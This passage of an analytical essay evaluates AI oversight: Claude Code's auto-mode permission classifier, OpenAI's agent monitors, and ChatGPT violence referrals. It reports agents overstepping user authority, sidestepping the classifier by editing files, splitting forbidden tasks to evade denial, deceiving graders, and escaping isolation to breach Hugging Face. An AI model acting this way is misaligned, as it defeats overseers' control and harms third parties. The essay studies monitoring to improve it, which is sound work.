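A similar failure occurs in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect in experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists. Cancer was present in about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

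Part of the change is a shift in threshold. People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. An earlier laboratory study that Evans and colleagues cite found that radiologists' AUC did not change with the share of positive cases. So a test with many cancers can give a correct AUC for a radiologist who will miss a far larger share of cancers in ordinary practice, where they are rare.

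A threshold shift doesn't seem to account for all the extra misses, though. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Assuming equally wide bell curves for the two kinds of case, that shift would raise the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, well below the 30% observed in the clinic. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly there, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

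People miss rarer targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Inattention seems to be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during a search and concluded that mind wandering caused most of the misses.

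In an experiment with 102 students, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted extra targets in the images and told the students afterwards where they were. This raised the detection of real targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Their paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, also lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image a person had not yet looked at. Airports already use a method similar to planting targets when they project images of weapons into scanned bags.

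Claude Code could plant fake dangerous commands among its prompts in the same way. But in another experiment, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Fake file deletions might therefore do little to help a user notice a leaked password, and they would give the user more prompts to review.

Research on unreliable alarms may fit the situation better, since a permission prompt interrupts people rather than leaving them to find something themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises findings that frequent false alarms lower operators' trust, slow their reactions and make them less likely to respond, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching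 road scenes ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings, and the results of earlier driving studies differ on how much reliability matters.

These findings support the general idea that people stop examining prompts that are nearly always harmless, but they don't predict how many dangerous commands a programmer will approve. Unlike an alarm, a permission prompt in manual mode appears for almost every action, suspicious or not. Programmers also have other work to do, unlike people searching an image, and approving is the quickest way to get on with it. A programmer may also read a command closely and still not understand what it will do.

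### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also claims that auto mode leads to less harm in practice. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on). Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

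This measures harm that happened, which is closer to what matters than a detection rate. But users chose their own mode, and the choice probably depended on the work. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will involve more of the databases and servers where serious harm is possible, so they could show more harm even if manual review works just as well. The bias could also make auto mode look worse, because people use it for long tasks that give the agent more chances to do damage.

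Anthropic's percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has more harm per session overall. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto ones. The percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven auto ones, so auto mode would be slightly worse per session, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions were harmful. This happens whenever auto sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

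That could happen if the safety systems also flag sessions in which auto mode stopped the agent from doing something dangerous. Such sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without changing the number of harmful ones. If the systems instead flag auto sessions less often than manual ones, the 2.6-fold gap understates auto mode's advantage. Anthropic reports neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't tell which is the case or how much of the gap could be due to chance.

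The model that graded the sessions may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. When auto mode wrongly treats something the user said as permission, a similar model may do the same and record the harm as something the user requested. The grader would then undercount the cases that auto mode misses. Human graders could estimate the size of this error by checking a sample of sessions from both modes, but Anthropic doesn't report such a check.

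Anthropic also sells the product and has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode. It says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest makes outside tests more valuable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the data, because the company has published unflattering figures too, including the 17% miss rate.

One of those tests provides only weak evidence that auto mode prevents attacks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had very few left to stop. Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by planting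 synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The rollout could have provided a much better comparison. Anthropic changed the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the built-in default on every plan with the later version 2.1.283. If the company had assigned the dates at random, as the SCREEN trial did for hospital wards, it could have compared serious incidents across all sessions under each default. Even without random dates, it could compare incidents in each group before and after the change.

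### Why an independent test found far more misses

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. An independent test gave a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, delete code branches or restart services. Each request makes the user's aim clear but may not specify exactly which items the agent should touch. Permitted and forbidden targets have similar names. For example, the agent may be allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and a language model judged each one against a list of permitted targets.

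| | Anthropic's tests | AmPermBench, all actions | AmPermBench, actions the classifier saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 52 | 142 | 91 |
| Share missed | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Safe actions | 10,000 real calls | 111 | 69 |
| Share wrongly blocked | 0.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |

Of the 142 unsafe actions, auto mode blocked 27. Another 51 never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files in the project folder. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it opened the file that listed the jobs and changed the entry. Auto mode lets such edits through on the grounds that programmers can review and reverse them later. The classifier allowed the remaining 64.

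The classifier's own mistakes let through more unsafe actions than the gap in coverage, which Ji and colleagues call their most consequential finding. The classifier checked 64% of unsafe actions and detected 30% of those, so it blocked 19% of all unsafe actions. Sending it every file edit would raise that share to 30%, if it detected the added unsafe actions equally well. A perfect classifier with the same gap in coverage would block 64%.

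Across the whole benchmark, auto mode blocked 19.8% of safe actions and 19.0% of unsafe ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether an action was safe. In the simulated production environments, it blocked 35% of safe actions and 25% of unsafe ones, apparently because it reacted more to the word "production" than to who owned the resource the agent was acting on.

These totals slightly understate auto mode's performance. When it blocked a group of service restarts, the agent often retried them one at a time, so one misjudgement could count as several false alarms. The mix of tasks also affects the totals. For job cancellations alone, auto mode blocked 47% of unsafe actions and 10.5% of safe ones, which is far from good but much better than chance.

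The difference between 17% and 81% comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, so the real miss rate may be higher than 17%. With only 52 actions, chance alone also leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%.

AmPermBench, by contrast, consists entirely of cases where it is hard to tell what the user has authorised. Anthropic says most of the misses it examined were of this kind. The classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. Both tests thus show the same weakness, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly.

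How much this weakness matters depends on how often real users give vague instructions. Agents do overstep when they get them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clearly the instructions stated the aim and the target, and between 56% and 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary. But a benchmark can't measure how common such instructions are in ordinary work. If a tenth of unsafe actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, it would be 49%.

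Auto mode has also changed since the April test. Its classifier now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and has extra rules, including one against commands on a shared computing cluster that reach beyond what the user named. Ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used a more recent version of Claude Code, also notes this.

### False blocks over a session

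A false alarm rate of 0.4% per call adds up over a long session. If calls were independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 calls would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. If only 100 of those calls reached the classifier and the 0.4% rate applied to those calls, the chance would be 33%.

The only customer figure that Anthropic reports is much lower. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a block, correct or not. At 0.4% per call, sessions with about 26 classifier calls would produce that figure. Gusto's sessions may be short. Blocks also tend to cluster, because an agent that is blocked often tries something similar next, and this lowers the share of sessions affected.

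A count of blocks can't show that auto mode is useful or that it doesn't slow legitimate tasks, though Anthropic describes the 10% as evidence of both. A classifier with the March error rates would be right in about 17% of its blocks if one call in a thousand were dangerous, and in 2% if one in ten thousand were.

Most blocks only make the agent retry, so the classifier can be useful despite a precision too low for an alarm that people had to answer. The agent prompts the user only when the classifier keeps blocking it. These prompts are rare and concern actions the classifier has repeatedly flagged as dangerous, so the research on rare targets suggests people would examine them more carefully than routine ones. Anthropic hasn't reported how often users approve them.

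## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and the Hugging Face breach

Auto mode's classifier checks an action before the agent takes it. The monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents checked actions afterwards, so its value depended on how quickly staff could respond. Four months later, OpenAI agents that this monitor didn't cover broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A separate security tool had raised a correct alert two weeks before the breach, but staff had let the agents continue.

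### Five months of monitoring coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor as a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read whole sessions, including the agent's tool use and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The monitor checked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level for staff to follow up.

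In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read every one. Many of these alerts came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked the agents. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Some alerts led to changes. In one session, an agent that was denied access tried to hide suspicious content and split a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps, before it gave up and found a permitted approach. OpenAI traced the behaviour to the wording of the agent's instructions and rewrote them. The new wording made similar incidents less common but didn't end them.

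The small number of alerts doesn't show that misbehaviour was rare, because a monitor with a very high threshold would also raise few alerts. The review came within 30 minutes of the end of a session, so if an agent did something harmful in the first hour of a ten-hour session, staff might not hear of it for another nine and a half hours.

### Employee reports as a test of the monitor

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported on their own, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that flagging every employee-reported incident "tells us little" if employees notice only the obvious cases.

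Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 180. Employees report 15 of the blatant cases. The monitor catches all 20 blatant cases and a fifth of the subtle ones, or 36. It has flagged every case that employees reported and 41 that they didn't, but it has detected only 56 of the 200 cases, or 28%.

The comparison is limited as evidence because whatever makes an incident easy for a person to notice, such as a deleted file, probably makes it easy for a language model to notice too. If employees came across incidents at random, the evidence would be strong, since a monitor with a detection rate of 28% would have about one chance in 200 million of flagging all 15 reported cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure the miss rate on real work with any confidence.

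### Alerts and decisions in the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The agents got out and went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates (times are in UTC):

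| Date | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Runs continue |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert follows the crash of an internal software store | Staff find that agents have administrator control of the store, take it offline and start on fixes |
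| July 7 | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet | No response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | No response until July 19 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | On July 17, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affects its own data |
| July 19, 12:03 | The security tool detects unusual account activity | At 17:37, staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
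| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

None of OpenAI's alerts came from the attack on Hugging Face itself. The July 19 alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and by then Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion. OpenAI learned nine days after the attack began that its agents were responsible, and only because staff were investigating something else.

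### Coverage, judgement and escalation

OpenAI wasn't running the monitor that reads agents' reasoning on these evaluations. It says it had concentrated such monitoring on internal coding rather than research. In March, it had said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that figure referred to coding agents. ExploitGym combined a highly persistent model with hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, so it carried far more risk than its share of traffic suggests. If evaluations like it make up 1% of a company's agent activity but half of the risk, a monitor that covers the other 99% of activity leaves half of the risk unmonitored.

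Even the coding figure may have been too optimistic by the summer. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system up to July 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), Rein and Kaufman roughly estimated that 75% to 94% of one class of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, and that about 10% of eligible traffic from internal coding agents went unmonitored between May and July.

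An alert did reach people on June 27, and they traced it to the right evaluation, so poor coverage doesn't explain what happened that day. Their decision is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking are normal there and most alerts about it would presumably be harmless. But the responders had also found the agents using an internal system to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network, which the test didn't call for.

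Whether to stop the run depended on how bad a breach would be compared with losing evaluation time, as well as on how likely a breach was. If a breach of another company is 200 times as bad as losing a few days of evaluation, staff should stop the run once they put the chance of a breach above 0.5%. Probably no one could have been confident that the risk was lower than that, although this is much easier to say in hindsight.

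On July 5, staff recognised a serious compromise and acted the same day, but they treated it mainly as a weakness in the software store. They closed the known routes and restarted the evaluations two days later with agents that still had the same reasons to look for a way out. By 00:06 on July 8, agents had reached the internet again.

After the breach, OpenAI found one of those reasons. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks beforehand might have prevented much of the trouble without any improvement in monitoring.

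One team had seen the agents' messages in May, as had the responders of June 27. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. They therefore judged the July compromise without knowing that it was part of a pattern. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams they must involve and who may pause the work.

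This account comes from OpenAI, whose own decisions are in question. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but readers can't see what the staff on call wrote at the time or how many similar alerts they were handling. Dozens of harmless alerts from ExploitGym that month would make alarm fatigue a likely explanation for the misjudgement, which would be harder to excuse if this alert was the only one.

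### The claim that a later monitor would have given a day's warning

After the breach, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation. OpenAI says in its report that the new system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems."

The claim is plausible because agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, which left plenty of time for such an alert. Detection was also fairly easy, since the models reasoned very openly about trying to deceive the automated graders and OpenAI saw no tampering that affected the records its monitors read.

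Replaying a known incident through a new monitor is a useful test. It can show that the recorded reasoning contained enough evidence, and that the monitor's threshold was low enough, to raise an alert. The test also uses real behaviour, whereas developers usually have to rely on invented attacks. A monitor that failed it would not be ready.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence about the next incident. A monitor that catches only half of such incidents would pass a test on a single incident half the time. Using thousands of recorded runs doesn't help much, because they all come from the same models attempting the same set of tasks. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour in its later reviews. If the same lessons went into the monitor, it was tested on an incident that had already informed its design.

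The replay also leaves out false alarms. To judge the new monitor, one would need to know how many other pages it would have sent in the same weeks. A monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run would have given even more warning, but staff would soon have ignored it. OpenAI also says its customer safeguards would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the test is meant to produce working attacks, so those safeguards would presumably also flag many runs in which the agents stayed within their permitted environment.

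An extra day's warning might not have changed the outcome either. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the July 5 alert more than five days before it. OpenAI has since changed its rule so that responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule might have stopped the run on June 27, but only if staff had counted unexpected hacking in a hacking test as a true alarm.

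A more demanding replay would cover the whole period from May to July and mix these agents' alerts with all the others. Responders who didn't know the outcome would then decide which runs to pause. This would test the responders as well as the monitor, but it would require finding staff who haven't heard about the breach.

### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, Layer 1 is a language model that acts as a reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then decide how to respond.

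As in Anthropic's newer classifiers for Claude, probes that use little compute run first, presumably so that the more compute-intensive layers need to examine only suspicious cases. An agent can also look up related records, which a reviewer reading a single transcript can't do. That would have been valuable in July, when the evidence was spread over many runs and several weeks.

These invented figures show what a chain of filters can do with a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful:

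| Layer | Harmful sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on | Harmful left | Harmless left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | | | 100 | 999,900 |
| Probes | 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 |
| Model reviewer | 85% | 2% | 77 | 1,000 |
| Investigative agent | 90% | 5% | 69 | 50 |
| Automated investigation | 95% | 10% | 65 | 5 |

Staff receive about 70 cases, of which 65 are harmful. If the probes sent their flags straight to staff, they would have to read about 50,000. However, the layers together miss 35 harmful sessions, although no single layer misses more than 15% of those that reach it.

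A company that published only the probes' detection rate could report 90% here, although the rate for the whole system is 65%. GovAI similarly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks passed later filters and reached a human reviewer. GovAI asks companies to publish the share that reach a reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, the fraction of activity they monitor and the time between an attack and its detection.

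Developers can't reliably fill in such a table by testing each layer separately on the same set of cases and multiplying the results. A harmful session that the probes catch is probably easier than average for the reviewer to catch, so the calculated detection rate would be too low. The reviewer is also more likely to wrongly flag a harmless session that the probes wrongly flagged, so the calculated number of false alarms would be too low as well. Running complete test cases through every layer avoids both errors.

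### Estimating misses by random sampling

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, through red-teaming, and through audits of its current internal traffic. Only an audit of current traffic can show how much real misbehaviour the monitor is missing now, and for that it has to include sessions that the monitor didn't flag. The simplest method is to pick some of these at random and send them through the same careful review as the flagged ones. Then:

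estimated misses = unflagged sessions × (harmful sessions in the sample ÷ sessions in the sample)

Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions a month. Its monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 of these are harmful. The company also reviews 20,000 random unflagged sessions and finds two harmful ones. That is one in 10,000, so the monitor missed about 1,000 harmful sessions. Its detection rate is therefore about 300 out of 1,300, or 23%. The company could not have calculated this rate from the flagged sessions alone.

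The estimate is very rough because the sample contains only two cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 3,600 misses, which corresponds to a detection rate between 71% and 8%. Even a sample with no harmful sessions would be compatible with up to 1,500 misses. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of harmful sessions, the company would have to review about 900,000 unflagged sessions and find no harmful ones, which would take 75,000 hours at five minutes per session.

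A language model could do most of this reading, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly labels one harmless session in 10,000 as harmful, it will flag about two sessions in a sample of 20,000 even when the monitor has missed nothing. People therefore need to check every session the model flags. They also need to read some that it labels harmless, because it may miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor, as Karne found with chatbots and their safety classifiers.

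The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily. Suppose it samples 10,000 of the 100,000 unflagged sessions with the highest probe scores and finds 40 harmful. That suggests about 400 misses in this group, with a much narrower range of about 290 to 540. It samples the other 10,000 from the remaining 9.9 million and finds none harmful, but this group could still contain about 3,000 misses. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about harmful sessions with low probe scores.

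Sampling also works better for frequent problems than for rare disasters. If a single breach involves 300 of the month's 10 million sessions and the monitor misses them all, a random sample of 20,000 has only a 45% chance of including one. A sample also covers only the activity that the company includes in the audit. If OpenAI had audited only its coding sessions in June, it would have learned nothing about ExploitGym.

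### Time to detect, decide and stop

An alert prevents harm only if the time to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent adds up to less than the time the agent needs to do the damage. OpenAI's record in July and its later targets look very different:

| Step | July 2026 | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 8 days 7 hours, from the first data taken from Hugging Face's servers to the alert of July 19 | Notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces |
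| Decide | 5 hours 34 minutes, from that alert to the first action to stop the runs | Pause after 30 minutes unless the alert is clearly false |
| Stop | By July 20, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs | Halt a job's output within 35 seconds of the order |

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system, announced in November 2026, for tracking and stopping models across the company's research computers. The 35 seconds are measured from when someone has decided to intervene. In July, detection took 97% of the time between the first data theft and the first attempt to stop the agents, so a faster way to stop them would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face.

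Faster decisions would have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems. The July 19 alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and by 16:00 they had taken full control of a host machine. If staff had met the later targets, they would have stopped the agents soon after 13:00.

A response within an hour would have prevented much of the Hugging Face breach, but not the theft of the first credentials. On July 11, 26 minutes after agents first got data from Hugging Face's servers, they posted its credentials for other agents to use. Most of the serious damage came later, since about 11 hours passed before the agents ran their first command on the servers.

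OpenAI now responds to some events without waiting for a person to decide. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers safeguards from training to release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stops suit a rule with few legitimate exceptions. They would work less well for something like suspicious reasoning, where many alerts may be false and each stop could interrupt days of useful work.

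The mechanism for stopping a model can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. Control Room is designed to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down, so a fault would interrupt research rather than leave models running with no way to stop them.

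Stopping one job may not be enough either. In July, OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models. It reported the shutdown complete by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. A central list of running jobs should make such oversights less likely, if every job is on it.

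## ChatGPT users at risk of violence or suicide

When OpenAI finds one of its own agents misbehaving, it can shut the agent down. If a ChatGPT user seems likely to hurt someone, the company can close the account, but the person is still free to act. Preventing the harm then depends on other people, such as parents or the police, and OpenAI has to decide when to tell them.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and either dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

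### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at her home and six people at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

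O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

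OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Other details come from unnamed sources. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on company sources, that about a dozen employees debated telling the police after the user described gun violence over several days. Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI in another case, adds in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of these employees wanted to contact the police and the company's leaders decided against it.

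The monitor flagged the right person more than seven months before the attack, and people read the flag and acted on it. A more accurate detector would not have helped with that account. The failures were choosing the wrong action and later missing the second account.

The reviewers may have applied their test correctly, since an attack seven months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. But a test that requires imminence will reject most early warnings, which give the police the most time.

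### What a ban or a referral could have prevented

A ban takes away one source of help with planning, and it may show the user that someone has noticed. But the user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and the ban doesn't alert anyone close to them. The company also loses track of the person unless it recognises the new account. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened her second account or what she used it for, so it is unclear whether monitoring it better would have helped.

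A referral would have gone to a police force that already knew her. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times in earlier years over concerns about her mental health. They had also once seized guns there and later returned them to the lawful owner.

A report of violent chats could have led to another visit, a psychiatric assessment or a new search for guns. Combined with what officers already knew, it might have convinced them that she was a danger to others. It might also have had no lasting effect. Nobody can say how likely a report was to prevent the attack, but the earlier police contact is a good reason not to assume it would have.

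### The base rate of attacks

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Suppose 100 of them are planning an attack and a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless users. It would flag about 10,000 harmless users and at most 100 planners, so its precision would be at most 1%.

That false alarm rate is already very low. The chatbot monitors that Karne tested were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and 1% of ChatGPT's users is 10 million people. For half of the flagged users to be real planners, the monitor would have to catch all 100 planners and wrongly flag only one harmless user in 10 million. If the monitor wrongly flags one user in 100,000 every week, it could flag up to 520,000 innocent people in a year.

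Human review can greatly reduce the number of flags. If reviewers reject 99% of the false flags and keep 80% of the real ones, the police hear about 100 innocent people and 80 planners. But these rates are optimistic, because reviewers have only text from a stranger and must tell a plan from a story, a joke or a burst of anger. They also need enough time, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

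### What one case can tell about the threshold

O'Leary says that under its current criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That may well be an improvement, but one attack can't show where the threshold should be. To set the threshold, OpenAI would need to know how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. These cases are easy to overlook because investigators reread an attacker's chats but have no reason to reread the chats of someone who did nothing.

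The table shows how much this number matters. It assumes that each referral leads to a police visit, that a visit to a future attacker prevents the attack one time in five, and that each attack would have killed eight people. All of these figures are invented except the eight deaths, which match Tumbler Ridge.

| Similar accounts for each future attacker | Police visits per attack prevented | Police visits per life saved |
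|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 50,000 | 250,000 | 31,250 |

Most people would probably accept 13 unnecessary visits to save a life. In the bottom row, the policy would save no lives overall if even one visit in 31,250 led to a death, for example because armed officers startled someone in a mental health crisis. The Tumbler Ridge case is compatible with all three rows.

OpenAI could roughly estimate which row is closest to the truth by applying its new criteria to every account it banned for violent content in June 2025 and counting how many it would now refer. It could then check court and news records to see how many of those users went on to attack someone, though this would miss some.

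Such a review might also find people who are still dangerous. According to O'Leary, outside experts began helping OpenAI refine its criteria several months before her February 26 letter. If the new criteria were already in use before the attack, OpenAI might have found the shooter's account in time by applying them to earlier bans.

### Referrals since the shooting

Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

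On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the new criteria increased the number of referrals.

The 200 people OpenAI referred to the police are one in 5 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI reported innocent people far less often than the monitor in the example flags them. But a company that refers so few people may be missing many who are dangerous.

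OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes both reports. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

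The Brazilian case may be a success, but it isn't one of the 200. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days, so he must have been arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began. The arrest also doesn't show that he would have carried out the plan. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. If that is right, a court would find it harder to tell whether he was describing a plan or a fantasy, because ChatGPT's replies could show what kind of exchange it was.

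The Florida case suggests that referrals cover much more than mass attacks. Stalking and threats within families are far more common than mass shootings, so the share of referrals that involve real danger could be much higher than the base rate of attacks implies.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figures would be how many referred users the police already knew about, how many had a weapon or a plan, and how many visits found no danger.

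The October announcement also included milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a harmless conversation by mistake does far less damage than sending police to someone's home, so OpenAI can set a much lower threshold for ending conversations. But like a ban, this doesn't stop the user from going elsewhere.

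### The number of suicidal users

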